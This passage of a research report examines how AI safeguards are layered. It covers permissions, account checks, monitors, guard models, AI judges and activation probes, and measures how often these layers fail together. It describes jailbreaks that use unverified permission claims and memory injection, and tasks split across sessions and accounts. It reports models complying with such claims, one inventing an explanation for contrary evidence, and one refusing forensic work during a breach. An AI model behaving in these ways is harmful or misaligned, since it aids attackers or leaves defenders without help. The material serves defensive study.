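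CaMeL also assumes that the user is trustworthy, so it protects the employee from the supplier's email but not the company from its own customers. The company can use the same tags to keep the new kettle's name from customers, by listing only staff as readers of any document that contains it. But a developer can't attach tags in the same way to what a model learned in training, such as how to attack a computer network. If some people may use that knowledge and others may not, the company needs a way to tell them apart.

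### Claims that no model can check

People who want an AI model's help with a crime often just say that they have permission. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, published an analysis of AI prompt logs and other files that hackers had accidentally left exposed. The hackers usually claimed to own the equipment or to have permission to test it, and the models complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding.

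One hacker wrote such a claim into an assistant's permanent memory so it would apply to every later conversation. Another was building a bulk email system, and the model objected that the plan was close to phishing. The hacker then made a single unverified statement about where the addresses had come from, and the model withdrew its objection and invented an explanation for the contrary evidence.

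The logs come from people careless enough to expose them, so we can't use them to estimate how often such claims work in general. Some models in the logs did better and asked for written proof of authorization, but such proof is easy to copy. Cisco Talos also found the workspace of an apparently legitimate researcher, which listed the machines he was allowed to test, the ones he had to leave alone and the reward for each type of flaw, and someone without permission could paste in the same list.

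Even a careful human who saw only the conversation could not tell the two apart, so more training of the generator or the monitor won't solve the problem. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do such work for a living.

Somebody therefore has to check the claim against evidence from outside the conversation, such as a contract or confirmation from the machines' owner. The natural place to do this is the account. The kettle company's assistant doesn't have to decide whether a customer who says "I work in marketing" is telling the truth, because marketing staff have a staff login.

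### Judging accounts instead of messages

An account also has a history, which can show repeated attempts at an attack. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had beaten classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI, but had triggered a great many flags in the process. A monitor that judges each message by itself ignores those earlier flags when it judges the next attempt.

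UK AISI recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions. It ran the attack on OpenAI's classifier from accounts exempt from bans, and says repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on an ordinary account.

Counting flags works well because an attacker collects them much faster than an ordinary customer. Suppose the kettle company's monitor wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, and the company suspends any account with five flags in a month. A customer who sends 100 harmless requests a month will get 0.1 flags on average. If wrong flags occur independently, the chance of getting five in a month is less than one in ten million. An attacker whose attempts set off the monitor half the time will reach five flags after about ten attempts.

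For some customers, though, wrong flags are not independent. A security tester whose work resembles an attack might set off the monitor on 5% of requests, and would then be more likely than not to lose the account within a month. Counting flags protects ordinary customers well, but it concentrates the harm on people with unusual but legitimate jobs.

Monitors can use signals other than the number of flags. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests looking for near-copies of requests the system has already refused, and for sudden changes of purpose within a session. Flagged requests also give the company new examples for retraining its classifiers, which Anthropic estimated it could often do within days. Retraining works less well against an automated attack than against a single trick, because the attacker can run the same search against the new classifier.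 If the company also suspends the account, the attacker at least has to find another one first.

Flagging individual messages doesn't help if each one looks harmless. Cisco Talos found hackers who had split risky work across sessions and files so that no single request revealed the project. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense that first searches past sessions for requests that may serve the same goal, then has a guard model judge them together with the new one.

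The search is the difficult part, because requests with a common goal may have no words in common. Liao and colleagues give the example of a robotics project that involves separate questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. They trained a small model to match requests by purpose instead of topic, and it found related requests better than much larger general-purpose models did.

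Judging requests together may matter more as generators improve. Liao and colleagues found that, in two model families, larger models tended to give answers that, when combined, were more useful for a harmful goal. GPT-5.2 partly refused about 19% of the questions, more than any other model tested, but what it did reveal was still often useful.

### One attacker with many accounts

An attacker can avoid all of these checks by spreading the work over several accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can defeat any monitor whose only inputs are the requests and account details.

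Suppose three new accounts each ask one harmless question. They may belong to three strangers, or to one attacker who will combine the answers. If the company receives the same information in both cases, any rule it follows will treat them the same way, so it can only stop the attacker by also refusing the strangers.

Sun and colleagues tested this with 91 tasks that models refuse when asked directly. Each task required four separate pieces of work on average, and the researchers collected over 11,000 harmless requests for the same pieces. If a monitor may refuse only 1% of these harmless requests and can't distinguish them from the attacker's, it will also refuse 1% of the attacker's requests, and all four will get through about 96% of the time (0.99⁴). If the attacker can retry each refused request once, that rises above 99.9%.

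Sun and colleagues tested ten real monitors, allowing each to refuse at most 1% of the similar requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every monitor either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded a limit. A company can be stricter with new accounts if its regular customers mostly use old ones, but the researchers show that this advantage disappears once attackers can retry and learn what gets through.

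The proof assumes that the attacker can get new accounts the company can't connect to the old ones. This is roughly true of a service that asks only for an email address, but much less true of one that checks passports or company records. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest reliable ways to link identities, a cost for each new identity, or permissions for particular kinds of work. Their result is a reason to check identities more carefully, at least for the most dangerous capabilities.

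### Trusted access

OpenAI and Anthropic now do this for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, users who pass stricter checks get more powerful tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), in April 2026 the highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organization, its security expertise and the defensive work they plan to do, and it doesn't approve everyone.

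Anthropic was more restrictive that spring, giving only about 40 organizations access to Mythos Preview. It expected to block high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it had better controls for limiting access to people it trusts. By September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would offer the most advanced cyber capabilities of its Astra model to only a handful of partners.

These programs establish who applicants are and what work they say they do, but a tester with a real job can still attack a system without its owner's permission. A company could reduce this risk by borrowing from CaMeL. If the owner confirms which machines the tester may attack, ordinary code can stop the agent's tools from connecting to any others. The researcher's list that Cisco Talos found would then limit what the agent can do, and the model would not have to decide whether to believe it.

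Criminals can also steal accounts that have already passed the checks. Axios reported that some of the hackers in the logs appeared to be using compromised business accounts. Verified accounts therefore still need monitoring, and a sudden change in the kind of work an account does is a reason to review it.

Both measures require people to give up some privacy. In June 2026, Gizmodo described an outcry over a new clause in Anthropic's privacy policy requiring some users to upload a government-issued ID. Critics feared that a few technology companies would decide who could use the internet. Anthropic's verification program for security work also requires most participants to let the company retain their data to watch for misuse. A monitor can search old conversations only if they are stored, and a thief or a court may then get hold of them.

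The best reply is to ask for this information only where the danger justifies it. It is reasonable to require a passport from somebody who wants help breaking into networks, but not from a customer with a question about a warranty. Companies can also keep the conversations under the customer's control, as Anthropic's enterprise monitoring system does. Designs like CaMeL can even improve privacy because, as Foerster and colleagues point out, a company's cloud model can do the planning while a model on the user's computer reads the private material.

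### Defenders in a hurry and attackers who go elsewhere

Access checks can also slow down the people they are meant to help. Cisco Talos reports that when intruders broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's main cloud model refused to analyze the forensic evidence, which delayed the response. A victim of a break-in can't wait for somebody to review an application. Security teams could get approval in advance, but a small company like the kettle maker may not think of this until it needs help.

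Attackers can switch to a model that nobody controls. One hacker in the logs wanted to find flaws in other people's apps, gave up on a model that kept refusing, and moved to an uncensored one that did the work quickly. Once a developer has released a model's parameters, anyone with the right hardware can run it without an account, identity check or monitoring.

This seriously limits what account checks can achieve, but they are still useful. The hackers mostly used closed models, even though uncensored ones were available, and the one who switched had first spent a lot of time trying to get the original model to comply. Presumably the closed models were better or more convenient. Account checks can keep that advantage from attackers for as long as it lasts, so they are most useful for capabilities that open models don't yet have.

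Permissions at the target don't depend on which model the attacker uses. If only staff accounts can open the launch plans, an outsider's agent needs a staff account or a flaw in the file system, whether or not its model has safeguards. Biasini gave companies similar advice: "Don't trust model guardrails." He wants them to log what AI agents do on their networks and to set up decoy systems that trap hostile agents.

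## How often real layers fail together

Even a company with good permissions and account checks has to rely on its generator and monitors within the conversations it allows. Whether a second monitor is worth adding depends on how often it misses the same attacks as the first. Designers have usually guessed how often two layers fail together from how different they look. Two studies from 2026 measured it, one with an adaptive attacker and one without.

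### Three meanings of "fail together"

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that people who say two layers fail together may mean any of three things: an attacker who prepares a separate attack for each layer can achieve the same harmful goals against both; the two layers miss the same input; or an attacker gets past the full stack with every layer switched on.

Suppose the kettle company uses a search for the word "Larkspur" and a classifier that catches riddles but misses names in tables. A customer can get the name past the word search with a riddle and past the classifier with a table. If the company attacks each layer separately, it will find that both can miss the name and may decide that the second layer adds nothing. If it runs the same answers through both layers, the classifier stops the riddle and the word search stops the table, so the pair appears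 to block every leak.

Neither test measures what a customer could do against all the layers together. The customer might ask for a table with a clue to the name in each row, so that the answer never contains the name and the classifier can't read it properly. One layer can also change what another receives. If the company tells the assistant to be careful with product names, its answers will change, and the classifier may be better or worse at judging the new ones.

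### Seven safeguards on two older models

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak safety training. They used 100 harmful goals from JailbreakBench, a public test collection. They later repeated the work on a small Llama 2 model, also from 2023, that refuses far more requests.

The strongest safeguard was a guard model that read both the request and the answer. Two probes read the generator's activations. A likelihood filter blocked prompts containing text to which the generator assigned low probability, and a simpler token filter looked for unusual tokens without using a model. Another safeguard was an instruction reminding the generator to refuse harmful requests. The last safeguard, a majority vote, altered some characters in four copies of the request, had the generator answer all four, and returned an answer from whichever group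 was larger, the refusals or the compliant answers.

The attacker was an automated search that used information about which safeguard was in place to adapt its prompts. With no safeguard, it succeeded on 74% of the goals. The guard model cut this to 3% and the majority vote to 65%. The other five safeguards left it between 72% and 75%, indistinguishable from no safeguard.

The researchers ran every search three times and compared which goals the attack had reached past each safeguard. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Repeated runs of the attack on the unprotected generator correlated about as strongly, at 0.62 on average, with no safeguards involved, so correlations of this size don't by themselves show that safeguards share weaknesses. Five of the 15 pairs exceeded 0.62, but by at most 0.026, which is small given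 that the three comparisons behind that average ranged from 0.56 to 0.66.

The agreement arises because some goals are easier to reach than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's proof. Suppose the attack always succeeded on the same 74 goals and always failed on the other 26. Any two runs would then have a correlation of 1, even with no safeguard installed, and two useless safeguards would appear to have exactly the same weaknesses.

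To allow for this, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each goal's difficulty by the attack's success rate against the unprotected generator. The average correlation among the same 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171 when they controlled for difficulty, so difficulty accounts for 71% of the original correlation. A second statistical method gave a share of 83%.

This doesn't make the safeguards independent, and an attacker benefits from overlapping failures whatever their cause. But it does mean that a designer can't use the experiment to decide which pairs to avoid. The result also rests partly on an automated grader. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with those of a human, who was one of the two authors, no pair exceeded the baseline.

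The results for Llama 2 are much less stable. The attack reached only about 15 of the 100 goals on the unprotected model, so a few goals could change a correlation a lot. The three comparisons between unprotected runs gave 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. The three runs together don't confirm the first result. The first two alone would have seemed to, because they gave a baseline of 0.50 and every pair was below it. Difficulty accounted for only 34% of the correlation on this model.

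### The same prompts, then the whole stack

To test whether two layers miss the same input, the researchers ran every safeguard on 800 prompts that the searches had produced against Vicuna. The likelihood filter and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30, while the guard model blocked 786.

The filter and the probe were perfectly correlated because, at the thresholds the researchers had chosen, neither did anything against this attack. A designer who saw only the correlation might conclude that the two had the same blind spot and replace one of them with something more exotic. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the unprotected generator in every such comparison, because a safeguard whose results exactly match the unprotected generator's adds no protection.

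They also attacked several assembled stacks. For comparison, they predicted each stack's attack success rate by counting the goals for which the separate attacks had gotten past each of its layers.

| Stack on Vicuna | Predicted success | Measured success | Success against the best layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and token filter | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
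| One probe and the instruction | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token filter and majority vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| All except the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. The six layers without the guard model did help when used together, but less than half as much as predicted. On Llama 2, the same six let through 6.3%, compared with a predicted 1.3%, while the best of them alone let through 5.3%.

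The paper attributes the gap between prediction and measurement to layers that interact. That may be part of the explanation, but random variation between runs would produce a similar gap by itself. An attack that could reach a goal sometimes fails through bad luck, and the prediction counts every such failure as protection. With the figures for the unprotected generator, the formula for the joint miss rate gives

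0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

so two runs would both succeed on about 67% of the goals. The method would credit two nonexistent safeguards with a seven-point improvement, which is about the size of the gap for each pair in the table. Whatever the cause, a company that works out the strength of its stack from separate tests of each layer will probably think the stack is stronger than it is.

### The guard model under a second attack

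The guard model may not be enough on its own, because its strong result in the table depends on the kind of attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested a language model that read the generator's replies and rewrote its own requests, trying about a thirtieth as many prompts as the original search. It reached 22% of the goals against the unprotected Vicuna, compared with 74% for the original search, but 19% against the guard model, compared with 3%.

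The researchers think the guard recognized the original search's prompts as jailbreak attempts, while the rewritten requests looked harmless. They add that the guard still has some value because 81% of the second attacker's attempts failed. But 78% failed without any guard, so the guard made little difference, and possibly none.

The effectiveness of other safeguards also varied with the attack or the model. The likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts from an older type of attack and none of the 100 from the adaptive search. When one set of prompts was tested with and without the majority vote, the vote cut the attack success rate on Vicuna from 76% to 54%. In a similar comparison on Llama 2, the rate was 15% without the vote and 17% with it.

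A miss rate or a failure correlation applies only to the stack, generator and attacker it was measured with. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same problem about network intruders, who choose which attacks to send.

### Judges and rules for agent actions

Yang studied newer models and a different task. The test used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as running a command on a server, and 560 of them should have been blocked. One of the five layers was a set of 174 fixed rules, and the other four were AI judges, one running on GPT-5.5 and three on versions of Claude.

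The layers could also send an action to a human for review, which makes it harder to say what counts as a miss. The GPT-5.5 judge did this with 47 of the 560 harmful actions. It misses 1.4% of harmful actions if someone is there to review the ones it sends, but fails to stop 9.8% if no one is. Yang reports every result both ways because the choice reversed five of the study's conclusions.

With referrals counted as catches, two of the Claude judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their failures had been independent, 1.1% of the actions, or about six, would have gotten past both judges. The actual figure was 5.2%, or 29 actions. The rules alone missed more than either judge, 13.4%. But only 1.3% of the actions got past both the rules and one of these judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independent failures.

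The effective number of layers, explained earlier, shows the same difference in larger stacks. These figures use the stricter count, which treats a referral as a miss.

| Stack | Layers installed | Effective layers |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 2 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| The three Claude judges | 3 | 1.5 |
| All four judges | 4 | 1.7 |
| The rules and any one judge | 2 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| The rules and all four judges | 5 | 2.8 |

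The last figure is very uncertain because it depends on only two actions that every layer missed. For the pairs of judges, the lowest possible value ranged from 1.02 to 1.17, and some pairs came close to their minimum.

Yang also looked at what a new layer would add to three judges. Across the four possible groups of three, the rules caught 86 of the actions the groups had missed, while a fourth judge caught 22. A layer's accuracy by itself was a poor guide to how much it would add. An extra set of rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that three judges together had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns, which alone missed 86% of harmful actions, still caught nine that the judges had missed. These results support Littlewood and Strigini's advice to choose each layer for its ability to catch what the others miss.

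On one of the three collections of actions, which covered cloud systems and other areas the rules weren't written for, the rules missed 46 of 87 harmful cases (52.9%). They missed about 6% on the other two, but their developers had tuned them on one and patched gaps that the other revealed.

The difference between rules and judges also shrank on data from another team, where every layer missed most of the 558 risky scripts. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, rule-judge pairs scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own collections. Pairs of judges still overlapped more, scoring 0.11 to 0.19, but the rules no longer looked close to independent of the judges.

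Even on the original data, Yang could not establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. The main test required strong evidence that any association between the rules and a judge was weak, and no pair passed it after correction for multiple tests. All four pairs passed a looser test, but so did two judges whose failures clearly overlapped, so that result is useless as evidence. The study found no overlap between the rules and the judges, but there may be some that 560 harmful actions were too few to reveal.

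Pairs of judges still overlapped, and the rules still complemented them, even when individual scores changed a great deal. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the harmful actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, partly because Sonnet 4.6 also blocked harmless actions much more readily. Yang also found that the service had answered 50 of 112 batches with an older version of Claude Opus than the one requested, usually without warning. A company that uses judges through an outside service may therefore be running a different stack from the one it tested.

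### Models from different makers

Buying judges from different suppliers may not reduce the overlap. When Yang added a judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, each pairing of it with another judge was equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers, no better than two Claude judges.

Larger studies of ordinary test questions have found similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

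This overlap directly affects monitoring. Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. In the kettle shop, if the assistant and the classifier both fail to recognize that a clue gives away the name, the classifier will pass an answer containing that clue.

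Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with their accuracy. Judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

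A guard built from the same model as the generator calls for particular caution, because *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judge their own actions more leniently, especially the harmful ones.

Newer results mostly support the 2025 studies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

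effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, the formula gives about 2.2, and adding more judges of this kind could never raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. The formula describes a panel that votes, so its results can't be compared with those for Yang's layers, any one of which can block an action alone.

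Using models from different makers may still help a little. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, several times what is typical among human forecasters.

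Some results don't fit the trend. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best models in its test, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models from the same family were not measurably more alike than others. The overlap in errors between different makers' models evidently varies with the task, so a company should measure it on its own traffic.

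Unlike these studies of ordinary questions, *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) involves an attacker. Its results suggest that who made the monitors matters much less than where they get their information. The paper ranked 66 pairs of monitors by how often the same attack fooled both. Pairs that relied on the same source of information ranked much higher, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Whether the monitors came from the same model family had almost no relation to the ranking (−0.10), and how often they failed together without an attack was only weakly related to it (0.14).

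If that result holds more widely, a low correlation between failures on ordinary cases is weak evidence that the layers will fail independently under attack. The result is also a reason to give a second monitor different evidence, such as whether the customer has a staff login.

Monitors can also share a flaw in their instructions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. If the kettle company's rules don't make clear whether a hint counts as revealing the name, every monitor trained on them may allow hints, whoever built it. Redundancy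 still helped, as in the original experiment. Groups of three programs using majority vote failed about a third as often as single programs.

### Hard cases or shared blind spots

A designer would benefit from knowing how much of the overlap comes from cases that are hard for any monitor and how much comes from blind spots that only similar monitors share. If a leak is hard for every kind of monitor to detect, the company needs more information or tighter permissions. If only language models miss it, a set of rules might catch it.

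The studies differ widely on how much difficulty explains shared failures. It explained 71% of the overlap in Alotaibi and Ahmed's main experiment and 48% under their second attack, while Yang's estimates ranged from 32% to 62%. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions made models only slightly more similar. In Kohli's main test, difficulty explained only 7% of the accuracy the panel lost through shared errors, or 14% with a finer measure.

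Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each study defines difficulty. Kohli treats a question as hard if 100 people disagree about the answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat a goal as hard to defend if the attack often reaches it on the unprotected generator. Yang measures difficulty by how many of the other layers miss an action, and the estimate fell from 54% to 32% when that count included the rules as well as the judges.

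Suppose every language model misunderstands a phrase that people find clear, because all the models learned from similar text. Kohli's method would count the errors as a shared blind spot, while a method that measures difficulty by asking other models would count the phrase as hard. So "difficulty" in some of these studies may include the similarity between models that the researchers were trying to separate from it, and better statistics on the same data won't fix that.

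Yang's study provides more direct evidence, because its rules caught many actions that three judges had missed. Those actions were therefore not hard for every kind of monitor to catch. This supports adding a layer that works differently, but only for the areas its rules cover.

Ghanem suggests testing whether a generator and a monitor share blind spots by comparing the monitor's miss rate on flaws the generator produced with its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. If the kettle company's classifier misses 20% of the assistant's leaks but 10% of leaks that people wrote, the ratio is 2, and the pair may share blind spots. The comparison is fair only if the two sets of leaks are equally hard to detect, which brings back part of the original difficulty.

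Until someone runs such tests on deployed systems, the evidence supports modest advice. A company should assume that a second AI judge adds much less protection than a full layer, even if it comes from another maker. A layer that uses a different mechanism or different information is a better choice, if it works on the cases the company faces. The company should then test the assembled stack with more than one kind of attack, because the guard model that looked almost perfect against one attacker did little against another.

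The exact figures are much less certain. The experiment with an adaptive attacker used 100 goals and two weak models from 2023, and the one with modern judges had no adaptive attacker. Both methods work best on defenses that often fail, because a correlation can't be calculated for a layer that never fails. If a good stack lets through one harmful case in a thousand, a tester needs about 10,000 harmful cases to see ten joint misses, and an adaptive attacker would have to search for a new way through in each case.

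## Whether a monitor that reads the generator's activations fails with it

A probe uses different information from a monitor that reads text, but all of it comes from the generator, so the probe could be a very good second layer or a very bad one. An attack works by changing how the generator processes a request, and the same change may make the activations look harmless. If a customer gets the kettle assistant to treat a guessing game about flowers as innocent, the probe may not detect anything wrong either. But the assistant has to connect the new kettle with Larkspur to answer "number seven," and that connection may show up in the activations even though the name never appears in the text.

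To find out whether a probe fails with the generator, we need to measure how often it catches attacks that have already beaten the generator. A probe that catches 90% of all attempts adds no protection if the generator would have refused those same attempts.

### Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer

Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. In symbols, its calculation at each token t is

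z_t = w · ψ_t + b

p_t = σ(z_t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here ψ_t is a list of the generator's activations at that token, from every layer. The probe learns only the weights w and the constant b. A score of 0 becomes a probability of 50%, and a score of 3 becomes about 95%.

For the smoothing in training, the researchers averaged each score with the 15 before it:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

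If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is still about −1.4. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

The labels cause a further difficulty, because each one covers a whole exchange. Suppose two of the kettle assistant's answers start with the same sentence about boiling times, and only one goes on to reveal the name. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give the shared sentence a 50% chance of being harmful, although nothing has gone wrong yet. The researchers therefore gave the most suspicious tokens the most weight:

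L = Σ a_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where a_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s/τ)

As before, y is the label and BCE is the penalty for a wrong estimate. The temperature τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores. A token with an average score of −3 gets about 1/400 of the weight of a token with a score of 3. The probe can therefore treat the opening sentence as harmless with almost no penalty, even when the answer later turns harmful. In a harmless answer, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, which is appropriate because one flag is enough to stop an answer.

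Smoothing and weighting each reduced the attack success rate, and using both reduced it further. Reading fewer layers made the probe worse.

### The cost of a probe

Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, to estimate how much computation a probe takes. A probe that reads all 46 layers of the 27-billion-parameter version, with 4,096 activations in each, needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. In 2025, Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the model they read, though it said the probes still needed testing against adaptive attacks.

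Running a probe still slows the service a little. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured the slowdown for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from their company, Reflection AI. With 64 users at once, a probe that shared the model's processors reduced output by 4.8%. Giving the probe its own processor cut the loss to 0.6% but added the cost of that processor.

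### Combining a probe with a classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teamers, none of whom had contributed to the training data. They compared it with two external classifiers, one built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other about a third its size. They set each monitor to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The attack success rate against the probe was about 1.4%, lower than against the smaller classifier and slightly higher than against the Haiku classifier. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

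Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked best. It let through far fewer attacks than either did alone, while averaging the two external classifiers helped only modestly. The researchers chose the weights for each average using the same exchanges they reported results on, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. But equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so tuning the weights can't explain much of the improvement.

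To explain the improvement from averaging, the researchers compared how the monitors ranked the exchanges from least to most suspicious. The probe's ranking correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two external classifiers' rankings did with each other. They conclude that the probe makes more independent errors. That is plausible, but a rank correlation covers every exchange, including the many that both monitors block easily. Two monitors could disagree about which of those is worst and still miss the same few attacks. The improvement from averaging is better evidence because it is measured by how many attacks got through.

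It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from reading activations. The probe reads the activations of Sonnet 4, a larger model than either external classifier, so it may catch different attacks because a more capable model has processed the text. A fairer comparison would have been a classifier built on Sonnet 4, which the researchers already had because they used it to label the probe's training data.

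### The probe as gatekeeper

Anthropic's production system combines the two scores only for the 5.5% or so of traffic that the probe passes on to a classifier built on Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score is

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the probe sends the classifier anything it scores above −2, and the system blocks any answer with a final score above 0. If the probe's score is −1 and the classifier's is 3, the final score is 0.8 and the system blocks the answer. If an attacker lowers the probe's score to −3, the classifier never runs. The classifier can therefore correct the probe's false alarms and borderline scores, but not harmful answers that the probe confidently scores as safe.

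OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the same order in a system meant to catch the company's own agents misbehaving. Activation probes come first and a model-based reviewer second.

A company can partly protect itself by also sending the classifier a random 1% of the exchanges that the probe lets pass. In Anthropic's system, this would increase the classifier's work by about a sixth. It would seldom stop any given leak, but if an attacker used the same jailbreak 100 times, the classifier would have a 63% chance of checking at least one of the exchanges.

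Bounty hunters found only one high-risk vulnerability in the production system, which suggests that its probe is hard to fool when attackers learn only whether the system blocked them. But the bounty hunters also had to overcome the generator's own refusals, so the result doesn't show how much the probe contributed.

### A probe that blocked none of the attacks

The probes in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* did much worse. The better of the two read a middle layer of Vicuna-7B and had a 0.933 chance of scoring a random harmful request above a random harmless one. It blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of the 300 prompts that the adaptive search produced against it. The attack lowered the average score by 66 points, and even the highest-scoring of these prompts was about five points below the blocking threshold.

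Adaptation to the probe may not fully explain why the probe did worse against this attacker than against Anthropic's recorded attacks, which were not adapted to it. The search did reject any candidate prompt that the probe would have blocked. But Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the probe on 700 prompts from searches aimed at other safeguards or at the unprotected model, and it blocked only 30 of them. Adding one fixed string of text to every plain request, with no adaptation, cut the number blocked from 89 to 22.

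Their figures also let us separate the attacks that would have succeeded against Vicuna without the probe from those that would have failed anyway. The counts below are approximate, and the last row includes the 100 prompts aimed at the probe.

| Prompts | Blocked, of those that would have succeeded | Blocked, of those that would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 4 of 7 | 85 of 93 |
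| The same requests with a fixed string added | 3 of 32 | 19 of 68 |
| Prompts from all the adaptive searches | 19 of 588 | 11 of 212 |

In every row, the probe blocked a smaller share of the attacks that would have worked on the unprotected model than of all attacks. The first two rows include few such attacks, and the difference in the last row is small. The pattern was much clearer on Llama 2, where the probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but almost none of those 514 would have worked on the unprotected model.

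The guard model, a separate network that reads the text, stopped about 577 of the 588 successful attacks in the last row. So this probe tended to fail when the generator did, on prompts that an external monitor could recognize. The guard model is also larger than Vicuna and has its own safety training, so the difference may not be due only to one monitor reading activations and the other reading text.

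### Attacks that had already beaten a large model

Alfano and colleagues found nearly the opposite with Beam. They replayed attacks that Shade, an automated red-teaming agent from the security company Gray Swan, had adapted to Beam. Shade had succeeded in 8.27% of its attempts. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded without Reflection AI's probe flagging them by the end of the successful turn, so the probe caught about 93% of the attacks that had beaten the generator. An attack that fools a generator therefore doesn't necessarily fool a probe that reads its activations.

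However, Shade got no feedback from the probe. It had found a successful attack for 77 of its 88 harmful goals before the researchers added the probe, and for 16 of those 77, at least one attack still worked afterward. An attacker who knew about the probe could start from the attacks that got past it.

The researchers set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in their validation data. A stricter limit on false alarms would let more attacks through.

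### Probes that read only the request

Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe read only the prompt, while Anthropic's and Reflection AI's also read the answer. This could matter a lot, because a prompt can disguise what the customer wants, but the generator usually has to work out the harmful content to write it.

Google's probes are a useful comparison because they also read only the input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained several probe designs on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a monitor. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each monitor missed.

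| Monitor | Known jailbreaks | Requests rewritten as narratives | Requests in very long prompts |
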